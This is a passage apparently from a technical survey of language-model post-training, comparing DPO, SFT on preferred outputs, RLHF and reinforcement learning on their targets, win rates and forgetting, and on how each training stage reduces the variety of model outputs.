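It is also unclear whether variants of DPO score better than the original in ordinary use. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 versions of DPO on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPOP, which penalizes lowering the probability of the preferred reply, scored 53.6 percent and plain DPO scored 49.8 percent, but with five runs each, the difference is not statistically significant after correction for the number of variants tested. There is better evidence that the choice of pairs matters than that the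 choice of loss does, at least where the two replies in a pair are often nearly the same.

### The old model times the raters' distribution

Displacement arises on the way to DPO's target or because the data leave the target undetermined. With enough comparisons of every reply, the optimum is unique, and its meaning depends on how raters choose. Dumoulin and colleagues work it out for raters who follow the Luce rule and so choose replies in proportion to an implicit distribution p*. DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards reproduce the raters' odds for every pair:

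β log [π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log [π(B) / π_ref(B)] = log p*(A) − log p*(B)

Solving for the model gives

π(y) = constant × π_ref(y) × p*(y)^(1/β)

DPO multiplies the old model's probabilities by the raters' distribution, which is first sharpened if β is below 1 or flattened if β is above 1. Suppose the old model gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the raters' distribution is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 1, the products are 0.30, 0.09 and 0.02. After rescaling, the new model gives A 73 percent, more than either distribution does. A reply remains common only if both distributions give it enough probability. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed the formula at β values of 1, 4 and 16, using a synthetic rater whose distribution has two peaks.

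If raters follow the Luce rule, the trained model equals p* only if the old model is proportional to p*^(1 − 1/β). At β = 1, the old model would have to give every reply the same probability, which no pretrained language model does. The trained model also equals p* if raters instead judge a reply by how much more probable it is under p* than under the old model, the rule that matches DPO's own formula. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that raters could judge this way if they discount the fluency that the old model already provides.

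A developer who believes in the Luce rule can change the loss so that the optimum is π_ref^(1 − α) × p*^α, rescaled, with α between 0 and 1. The advantage of this weighted geometric average over DPO's product is that training leaves the old model unchanged if it already matches the raters, whereas DPO sharpens it further.

### Imitating only the preferred outputs

A simpler way to use preference pairs is to discard the rejected outputs and run SFT on the chosen ones. Like rejection sampling, this is likelihood training on a filtered distribution. If both replies in each pair come from the same model, Zhang and Ranganath show that the target is

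π(y) = 2 × π_old(y) × (average chance that y beats a reply from the old model)

A reply's chance of being preferred cannot exceed one, so a single round of this training can at most double the reply's probability. DPO has no such limit. The table compares the two methods at their optimum, using the old model and Luce-rule raters from the last example.

| Model | A | B | C | Win rate against the old model |
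|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50.0% |
| SFT on preferred outputs | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54.1% |
| DPO, β = 10 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 50.9% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 56.9% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | almost 0 | 62.1% |

SFT is close to the raters' distribution here only by coincidence. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, in general, its win rate is 50 percent plus twice the variance of the replies' average chances of winning. If the old model's replies are all about equally good, imitating the winners barely improves the model. Developers can gain more by sampling more varied replies or by filtering more strictly, for example by keeping only the best of many.

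Rafailov and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on preferred summaries did not significantly improve their initial model. They trained their DPO model from the same initial model on the same pairs, so its improvement came from the rejected summaries or the way DPO uses them. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two parts of DPO's update and suggests that the push away from rejected outputs helps mainly on unfamiliar prompts, late in training.

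### Which methods track the win rate

Because Zhang and Ranganath regard win rate as the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone, they judge training methods by two properties. A method has win-rate correspondence if improving its objective always improves win rate. It has win-rate consistency if its optimum reaches the highest possible win rate as the penalty for deviating from the reference model shrinks to zero.

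Maximizing win rate directly has both properties when there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model. RLHF is a method of this kind if the Bradley–Terry model holds. With a penalty, the objective may improve because the trained model stays closer to the reference model, rather than because its win rate rises.

DPO shares RLHF's target, so it has consistency, but it lacks correspondence, partly because it trains on a fixed set of pairs. Zhang and Ranganath prove that it would lack correspondence even with fresh samples, because its loss measures how well the model predicts verdicts, not how often the model's replies win. They advise developers to choose among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate rather than loss. SFT on preferred outputs has neither property, because its optimum is just the filtered distribution.

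In theory, then, RLHF ranks first, DPO second and SFT last. Experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, did not produce this order. SFT and DPO with a strong penalty improved about as much as the theory predicted, but RLHF improved much less than predicted. To check whether errors in the reward model were the cause, Zhang and Ranganath replaced it with the judge they used to measure the win rate. The table shows the results on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

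| β | RLHF with a learned reward model | RLHF with the judge itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.5% | 42.0% |
| 0.01 | 63.9% | 55.1% |
| 0.1 | 69.4% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 54.6% | 48.6% |

A perfect source of preferences made the outcome worse at every β. Across 72 combinations of objective, β, preference source and dataset, the final training loss predicted the win rate, while neither β nor the preference source had a statistically significant effect. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well developers optimize an objective matters more than which objective they choose. This fits the original DPO experiments, where DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. However, both comparisons used small models and particular implementations of PPO, so they are better evidence that reinforcement learning is hard to run well than that the objectives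 are interchangeable.

Studies have found that PPO beats DPO on preference data with little diversity. Raheja and Pochhi's theoretical explanation is that DPO needs data covering the replies of any model that training might produce, while online reinforcement learning methods such as PPO need data covering only the best model's replies.

### Image generators without likelihoods

All of these methods need the probability of an output, and a diffusion model has no simple formula for it. The model can reach the same image through countless sequences of denoising steps, and the image's probability is a sum over all of them.

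Diffusion-DPO, a 2024 adaptation of DPO, avoids the sum by working with whole denoising sequences. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that the method uses Jensen's inequality, under which a convex function of an average is never greater than the average of the function. Moving the average over steps outside the loss gives an upper bound on the loss that trainers can compute one step at a time. They then replace each step's log-likelihood with the usual diffusion training error.

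In practice, a trainer adds random noise to the preferred and the rejected image and has both the current model and the reference model predict that noise. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the loss in terms of these errors. With E for the current model's squared error and E_ref for the reference model's,

Δ = [E(preferred) − E_ref(preferred)] − [E(rejected) − E_ref(rejected)]

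loss = −log σ(−β T ω Δ)

where T is the number of steps and ω a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The loss falls when the model improves more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. It also falls when the model gets worse at both, provided it gets worse faster at the rejected image, so the weakness behind likelihood displacement carries over.

One-step generators, which turn noise into an image in a single pass, don't even have denoising steps to compare. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, estimate the direction of improvement from samples instead. Their method, DrPO, repeats four steps:

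1. Generate 24 images for one prompt, rank them with a reward model, and form 12 pairs of winners and losers.
2. Convert the images to numerical features. For each image, compute a direction toward nearby winners and away from nearby losers.
3. Add a pull toward images from the original generator and away from the current one's. This does the work of the KL penalty.
4. Train the generator to produce features slightly further along the combined direction.

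Jiang and colleagues tested DrPO on SDXL-Turbo, a one-step image generator. They ranked the samples with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. On test prompts, the average PickScore (times 100) rose from 22.45 to 23.66, compared with 22.77 for a version of DPO adapted to one-step generators. This gain is unsurprising because training optimizes PickScore, but the score from ImageReward, a separate reward model, also rose from 9.36 to 12.46 on their scale, compared with 10.44 for the adapted DPO.

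Each score applies to a single image, so these scores measure quality but cannot detect lost variety. A generator that made the same excellent image for a prompt, whatever noise it received, would score very well. Measuring variety would require comparing several images made for the same prompt. The pull toward the original generator may help preserve variety, but Jiang and colleagues tested only its effect on quality. On SD-Turbo, a smaller generator, removing the pull raised PickScore from 23.49 to 23.55 and lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, from 26.22 to 25.88.

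## What preferences add that samples lack

A model trained by likelihood learns to reproduce the mistakes in its examples, and more examples from the same writers will not help. Preference comparisons can help because raters mark some answers as worse than others, and they can often recognize a better answer than they could write.

Judging replies is also quick. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang et al. (2022) had contractors rank four to nine replies to a prompt at a time. Ranking nine replies produces 36 preference pairs.

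In the best-known InstructGPT result, contractors preferred the replies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Between models of equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. However, GPT-3 was a base model, so these figures measure the combined effect of SFT and preference training. Comparing the largest InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only had SFT gives a better measure of the effect of preference training, and InstructGPT won 73 percent of the time. Some of that gain may come from the extra prompts and labor that went into the comparisons. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the gain does not just reflect the tastes of those who had.

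### Improving on weak answers

If comparisons contain information that the answers lack, a model might learn from pairs in which both answers are worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs with answers from many language models, and removed the answers of any model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, using either SFT on the preferred answers or DPO on the pairs. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

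| Model | Before training | SFT on preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the models' performance toward the level of the answers they were trained on. DPO moved the models in the direction from the worse answer to the better one, and a model can keep moving in that direction after it has surpassed the better answer.

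In a test with bold headings, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer before further training. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it used 81.1, and almost every word had become a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged. The pairs showed that three headings were better than two, but not how many would be too many.

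Geng and colleagues also tried the idea on a full training recipe, Tülu 3. Its original preference data came from the answers of strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge. They instead used answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred and answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, with no judge. DPO on these pairs raised the average score of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

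Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the Tülu model overall, but scored twice as high on MATH, a set of competition problems (63.1 against 31.2), so some of the improvement there may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. Grade-school mathematics is a cleaner case because the answers came from models that were both weaker than the Tülu model. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from models that scored 66.2 and 39.2, the Tülu model improved from 76.0 to 79.8.

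A simple classifier for yes-or-no questions shows how preference training can improve a student model even when both of its teachers are poor. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and it is more accurate the closer its direction is to the correct one. Preference training moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. Because the stronger teacher is closer to the correct direction, this difference always points partly toward the correct direction, however poor both teachers are.

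Suppose a student model is right 70.5 percent of the time, its two teachers are right 47 and 40 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Moving the student by a tenth of the difference between the teachers raises its accuracy to 70.8 percent, while moving it a tenth of the way along the stronger teacher's direction alone lowers it to 70.1 percent. Moving it by half the difference lowers its accuracy to 68.6 percent because the teachers' errors build up, so preference training has to stop before these errors outweigh the gain.

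A difference in quality between the two answers in a pair is not always enough to improve a model. The Tülu model got worse when trained on pairs in which the preferred answer came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected answer came from a Qwen model with 32 or 14 billion parameters. Both answers became less probable during training, as in likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both answers are much better than what the model can write itself.

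### Why a separate reward model often helps

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that RLHF often produces better models than DPO, even though RLHF's extra step of fitting a reward model seems wasteful. The reward model cannot contain more information about the raters than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling new replies from the language model adds no new human judgments.

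They prove that under ideal conditions the two routes give the same answer. Suppose every reward must be the log-probability that some language model gives to the reply. Fitting such a reward to the comparisons by maximum likelihood picks out a language model, π̂. The second step then looks for the model π with the highest average reward plus entropy, where the entropy term takes the place of the KL penalty. This quantity is

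average of [log π̂(y) − log π(y)] over replies from π = −KL(π ‖ π̂)

The reinforcement learning objective is highest when π equals π̂, so reinforcement learning returns the model that the first step already found. A similar theorem covers DPO and RLHF with a reference model. Both results assume perfect optimization and a reward model that can represent exactly the same rewards as the language model can.

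To find out which assumption fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts in two ways. Both used DPO, so a difference in optimizers could not explain the results. The first trained on the human comparisons directly. The second fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the language model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward-model method had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all or only some of the comparisons. It could also improve a model already trained with DPO on those comparisons.

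They then considered five explanations, most of them from earlier work.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence that it is not the whole story |
|---|---|
| Samples from the current model are more informative | The labels on these samples come from a reward model that learned only from the original comparisons |
| RLHF keeps the model closer to the reference model | Both routes used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
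| Additional samples make optimization easier | Nearly tripling the training data with new prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models can make use of more varied comparisons | The reward model still improved a DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single SFT model |
| Reward models are better at judging unfamiliar text | They were also better on familiar text, which this explanation does not account for |

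Swamy and colleagues argue that scoring is simpler to learn than generating. In their maze example, a scorer only needs to check that a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but a model that generates paths has to choose the right turn in every cell. Similarly, an ordinary reward model scores a finished text once, while DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it has to capture which next token leads to a good ending from every unfinished text. If a simple scorer can be learned from fewer comparisons, fitting one first narrows the search to language models that are optimal for some simple scorer.

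In line with this, reward models much smaller than the language model picked its best summaries about as well as reward models of the same size, and reward models larger than the language model did no better. Ouyang and colleagues had also used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train language models with up to 175 billion parameters.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when scoring is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and the reward model improved the win rate by about one point at most. They also tested it with ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. Scoring is as hard as generating in this case because it requires knowing the human summary, which could then be copied. The reward model gave no improvement in this second test.

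The two-word test is the weaker evidence because a fixed set of comparisons covers far more of the possible two-word summaries than of the longer ones, and good coverage would also help DPO. This objection does not apply to the ROUGE-L test. Still, all the experiments used small models on one task. The theory also implies that the gap would vanish with unlimited comparisons, but nobody has observed this.

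### The preference signal and fresh samples

In these experiments, the reward model's advantage depended on having new samples to score. Many comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning change both the training signal and the source of the answers, so it is easy to credit preferences with a benefit that comes from training on the model's own outputs. Research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities during training on a new task, helps separate the effects of these two changes.

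Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B on science questions with four methods.

| Source of answers | Learns only from correct answers | Also makes incorrect answers less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO with no reference model |
| New answers from the model itself | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO and REINFORCE, which train on the model's own answers, preserved more of its earlier abilities than SFT and SimPO. Their reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, so no human preferences were involved. With this reward, REINFORCE amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, and it preserved abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO forgot about as much as SFT, although it learns from contrasts between good and bad answers. The benefit therefore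 came from training on fresh samples from the model.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also used rewards that a program can check and found large differences with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means that other abilities improved slightly.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss on other tasks | GRPO gain | GRPO loss on other tasks |
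|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference to forgetting. In experiments with Qwen models, the model also forgot little under SFT if it generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but generating them only once, before training, was not enough. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses SFT, mixing some of the model's own outputs into later training. In its hardest test, this cut the average drop in score on earlier tasks from 13.9 points to 0.65.

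One possible reason is that outside examples contain habits unrelated to correctness. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are equally good replies to 2 + 2, but a teacher may favor one of them. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified classifier, fitting such a habit can cause errors on a task the classifier had mastered, even if every example is correct. A correctness reward doesn't have this effect in that setting because it gives these wordings the same score. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens in the examples that contradict a confident prediction by the model. Leaving those tokens out of training nearly eliminated the forgetting.

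Shenfeld and colleagues propose a more general rule, that forgetting depends on how far the tuned model's answers to the new task have moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. In a small digit-recognition task with many correct ways to label the images, they worked out which correct labels required the least movement from the original model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an exception to the rule, in which the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skill than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence.

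More recently, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) disputed how much fresh samples matter. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, they repeated several of these comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. In the MMLU experiment with Llama, SFT then matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, these settings lowered SFT's score on the new task by about 1 point but reduced forgetting elsewhere by about 9 points. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training on the initial model's answers, but found that the model learned too little.

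Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained a small student model to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities on texts generated by either the student or the teacher. The training signal was the same in both cases. At the lower learning rate, the student's average score on other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11 to 14 points, whichever model generated the texts.

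Fresh samples still have some advantages. In the same study, they helped student models solve harder Countdown puzzles. Joshi and colleagues found that self-distillation, in which a model learns on its own outputs from a copy of itself that has seen the example answer, worked across a wider range of settings than SFT. It gained 26.7 points on bar exam questions and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while carefully tuned SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. But self-distillation learns from example answers, so this is not an advantage of preferences either.

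### When samples are the better signal

Where good examples are plentiful, SFT can do as well as reinforcement learning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did less well. SFT on about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number used in reinforcement learning, nearly matched the reinforcement learning score. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers closed the remaining gap, perhaps because many of these contain correct steps.

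Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the best mixture of solutions outperformed reinforcement learning, but the model already trained with reinforcement learning had generated 90 percent of that mixture. SFT could therefore rely on samples alone because another method had already produced them. When no such samples are available, a reward or a comparison may be the only way to get them.

The source of the examples also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used solutions from Qwen3-32B to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model. The Gemma model forgot much more, which the paper attributes to a poorer match with Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science outside its training data, the smaller Qwen model beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. Examples can also teach behavior that a model rarely produces on its own, which may be why SFT improved instruction-following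 more than GRPO did in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Samples also work better than comparisons when the developer cares how often each answer appears, as in a model that simulates survey respondents, because comparisons do not determine those frequencies. Liang and colleagues treat a teacher's choice among equally correct answers as a nuisance because learning it can damage the model's other abilities, but a survey model is meant to learn those choices.

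## Loss of variety in outputs

Post-trained language models give less varied answers than their base models or people do. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared human stories posted on Reddit with stories that ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote for the same prompts. For each reference story, an automated method picked which of two other stories had the more similar narrative. When one of the two came from the same model as the reference, the method usually picked it; for most of the larger models, it did so in 80 to 90 percent of cases. When the reference and one of the two were by people, it picked the human story 31 percent of the time. The method agreed with human annotators on 82 percent of 100 sampled comparisons.

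The tilted distribution partly explains the loss of variety, because a low β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. But it doesn't explain why equally good answers should receive different rewards.

### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favor the more familiar of two equally good replies. They call this typicality bias and base it on findings from psychology, such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they encounter often. A base model gives familiar text a high probability, so they use that probability to represent typicality:

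r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the reply's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. To find the effect on training, substitute this reward into the tilted distribution. The exponential of α log π_ref(y) / β is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, which combines with the π_ref(y) already in the formula:

π*(y) = constant × π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

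Without the bias, γ is 1, and two equally useful replies keep the odds that the reference model gave them. Any positive α raises γ above 1 and favors the reply that was already more common. For example, if the reference model splits 60/40 between two equally useful replies, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, then γ is 6, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4, and the split becomes about 92/8. With β = 0.05, it becomes about 99/1.

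Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

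Those values can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the test used the average log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If two 100-token answers have a 60/40 split, their log-probabilities differ by 0.41 in total, or 0.004 per token. With α = 0.57 per token and β = 0.1, the split would shift only to 60.6/39.4. The bias matters more when one answer's wording is consistently more predictable than the other's. A gap of 0.1 per token would multiply the odds by 1.8 at β = 0.1, and by about 300 at β = 0.01.

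Equally correct replies can also differ in usefulness. A clearer or better organized reply may be both more probable under the base model and more helpful, in which case part of the measured α reflects quality rather than bias. So the test is good evidence that raters lean toward typical text, but weak evidence of how much variety is lost as a result.

The derivation also treats the base model and the reference model as the same, but preference training usually starts from an SFT model. Typicality bias can only reduce the variety that remains after SFT, and measurements at each stage of training show how much variety remains at that point.

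### Stage by stage through Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which belong to three lines of training from the same base model:

- The Think line, which produces the reasoning model, goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR.
- The Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT model. It then has its own SFT on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by DPO and RLVR.
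- The RL-Zero line applies RLVR directly to the base model.

They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested topics. For the reasoning models they scored only the final answers. They used four metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| SBERT | Average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings |
| Vendi Score | Effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16, based on the same representations |
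| EAD | Distinct word sequences, compared with the number expected by chance |
| NLI | How far the answers contradict one another, according to a trained classifier |

The next table gives the changes in SBERT diversity, as percentages of the base model's score averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
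| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line's SFT began with a model that had already lost 62 percent of its variety, so the broader data restored some of it. Because the second line was built from the first, the two are not independent tests of how SFT data affect variety. Instruct-style SFT on the base model might have removed more or less than 38 percent.

The outputs became less varied in meaning but not in wording. Across all tasks, the effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while EAD, which measures variety in wording, stayed level or rose. In the Think line's stories, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while SBERT diversity, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

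The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The table shows SBERT diversity at each stage of the Instruct line for four of them.

| Task | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |

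In the Instruct line, variety collapsed at DPO for news summaries and TruthfulQA, but SFT removed most of it in stories and on contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues' description of the line as collapsing at DPO therefore fits only the first two tasks.

A large loss of variety at SFT is expected when the examples are narrow. But the Instruct line's examples came partly from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so those models' own preference training may have caused some of the loss.

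The DPO stage involved little human preference. Ettinger and colleagues report that, in the Think line, the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. No rater chose between the answers, so human typicality bias cannot have affected these labels. The stage reduced variety only slightly and improved the model's mathematics and coding, whereas further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered its scores.

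RL-Zero's result shows that reinforcement learning can leave most of a base model's variety intact, but RL-Zero used programmed rewards, so it is not a test of preference training. The RL-Zero models were also much less capable, solving 50 to 61 percent of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for the final Think model.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models' answers alike. They report that variety did not recover when they suppressed the reasoning. Their scores support this for most tasks, but the diversity of summaries increased, from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts. The quality of summaries also fell sharply, so at least some of the added variety probably came from errors.

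### Fewer wrong answers, and fewer kinds of right answer

Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model's varied mistakes disappear as it improves. To separate this loss from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and calculated diversity twice, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. For example, if the first score falls by 0.10 and the second by 0.06, 60 percent of the drop is narrowing among correct answers.

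By this measure, narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83 percent of the drop in variety in instruction-following and 57 to 64 percent in mathematics. In programming, it accounted for 38 percent on the MBPP benchmark and less than 10 percent on HumanEval. The HumanEval figure is probably too low, because the metric was designed for sentences. Karouzos and colleagues compared the programs' syntax trees instead and found that the Think model's correct solutions had similar structures.

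Narrowing reduces the benefit of methods that sample many answers, such as majority voting, which keeps the most common answer. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's score on grade-school mathematics by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had less room to improve, however, because it was already right 93 percent of the time. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed were both about 49 percent accurate. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model worse because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question was designed to test.

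Individual answers can improve even as variety falls. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the final Think and Instruct models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, although they were 63 percent less varied. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half its comparisons. The Think and Instruct models are clearly better for a user who wants a single story, but a user who asks them for twenty story ideas may get only a few different ones.

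### Studies that blame preference training

The view that preference training causes the loss of variety dates to at least 2022. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) supported it, finding that RLHF produced less varied outputs than SFT. Later studies of open models have reached conflicting conclusions, sometimes about the same model.

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had 7-billion-parameter OLMo and OLMo 2 models continue stories from 53 Reddit writing prompts, each with at least 50 human responses. They attribute the loss of variety mainly to DPO, citing a steep fall in Recall, the share of human stories that lie close to some generated story, and in MAUVE, a score for how closely the generated stories match the human ones overall.

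Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, also attributes the loss of variety to DPO. Liu drew ten answers to each TruthfulQA question from each of three successive versions of Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B. All ten answers were essentially the same on 0 percent of questions for the base model, 1.5 percent after SFT and 4.0 percent after DPO.

By contrast, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found that most of OLMo 2 7B's loss of variety happened at SFT. They took ten answers to each prompt and used a separate language model to measure how hard the tenth was to predict from the other nine. If the answers are all alike, the tenth is easy to predict. They multiplied this measure by one of plausibility so that gibberish would not count as variety. The average score on general requests was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281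 after RLVR. The order was the same on a second set of prompts. They used at most the first 100 tokens of each answer, which may exaggerate the effect of SFT if it teaches a model stock openings.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens a model is effectively choosing among, for two sizes of OLMo 2 writing stories. SFT lowered it more than DPO did in the smaller model, but DPO lowered it more in the larger one. The table collects these results, with the figures for Khoriaty and colleagues and for Liu given as percentages of the base model's score.

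| Source | Measure | Model | Drop at SFT | Drop at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues | Surprise at one answer given the others | OLMo 2 7B | 32% | 9% |
| *LLM Probability Concentration* | Branching factor | OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| *LLM Probability Concentration* | Branching factor | OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | Recall of human stories | OLMo 2 7B | Smaller | Larger |
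| Liu | Average number of distinct answers | Zephyr | 7% | 7% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the metrics. Three of these measurements are of the same model, OLMo 2 7B, and only Recall identifies DPO as the source of the loss. Recall falls when generated stories become more alike, but it also falls when they all move away from human writing, even if they remain as varied as before. Some of the drop at DPO may therefore be a change in style. Peeperkorn and colleagues also measured the spread among stories for a single prompt, without comparing them to human stories, and this spread declined more steadily from stage to stage.

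Liu's main measure has a different weakness, because it changes only when the last alternative answer disappears. The average number of distinct answers fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages removed about the same amount. The entropy of the next-token probabilities is better evidence for blaming DPO, since it fell by 0.12 at SFT and by 0.28 at DPO.

The training recipe also matters. When Liu repeated the test on Tülu 3, which had gone through SFT, DPO and RLVR, only 0.5 percent of questions got a single answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that, in another set of models, the branching factor for stories fell from 4.05 to 2.35 at SFT. Further training lowered it to 2.17 with DPO or 2.19 with PPO, so the choice between the two preference methods made little difference. However, Liu also cites a result from Zhang and colleagues in which DPO roughly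 halved a diversity score, from 20.8 to 10.8 percent.

Preference training generally reduces variety, but SFT often reduces it by as much or more. Which has the larger effect depends on the data, the size of the model and the task. Typicality bias can explain at most the part of the loss that comes from raters' choices. Most of these measurements come from the OLMo models, so the results could be different for commercial assistants, whose intermediate versions outsiders can't test.

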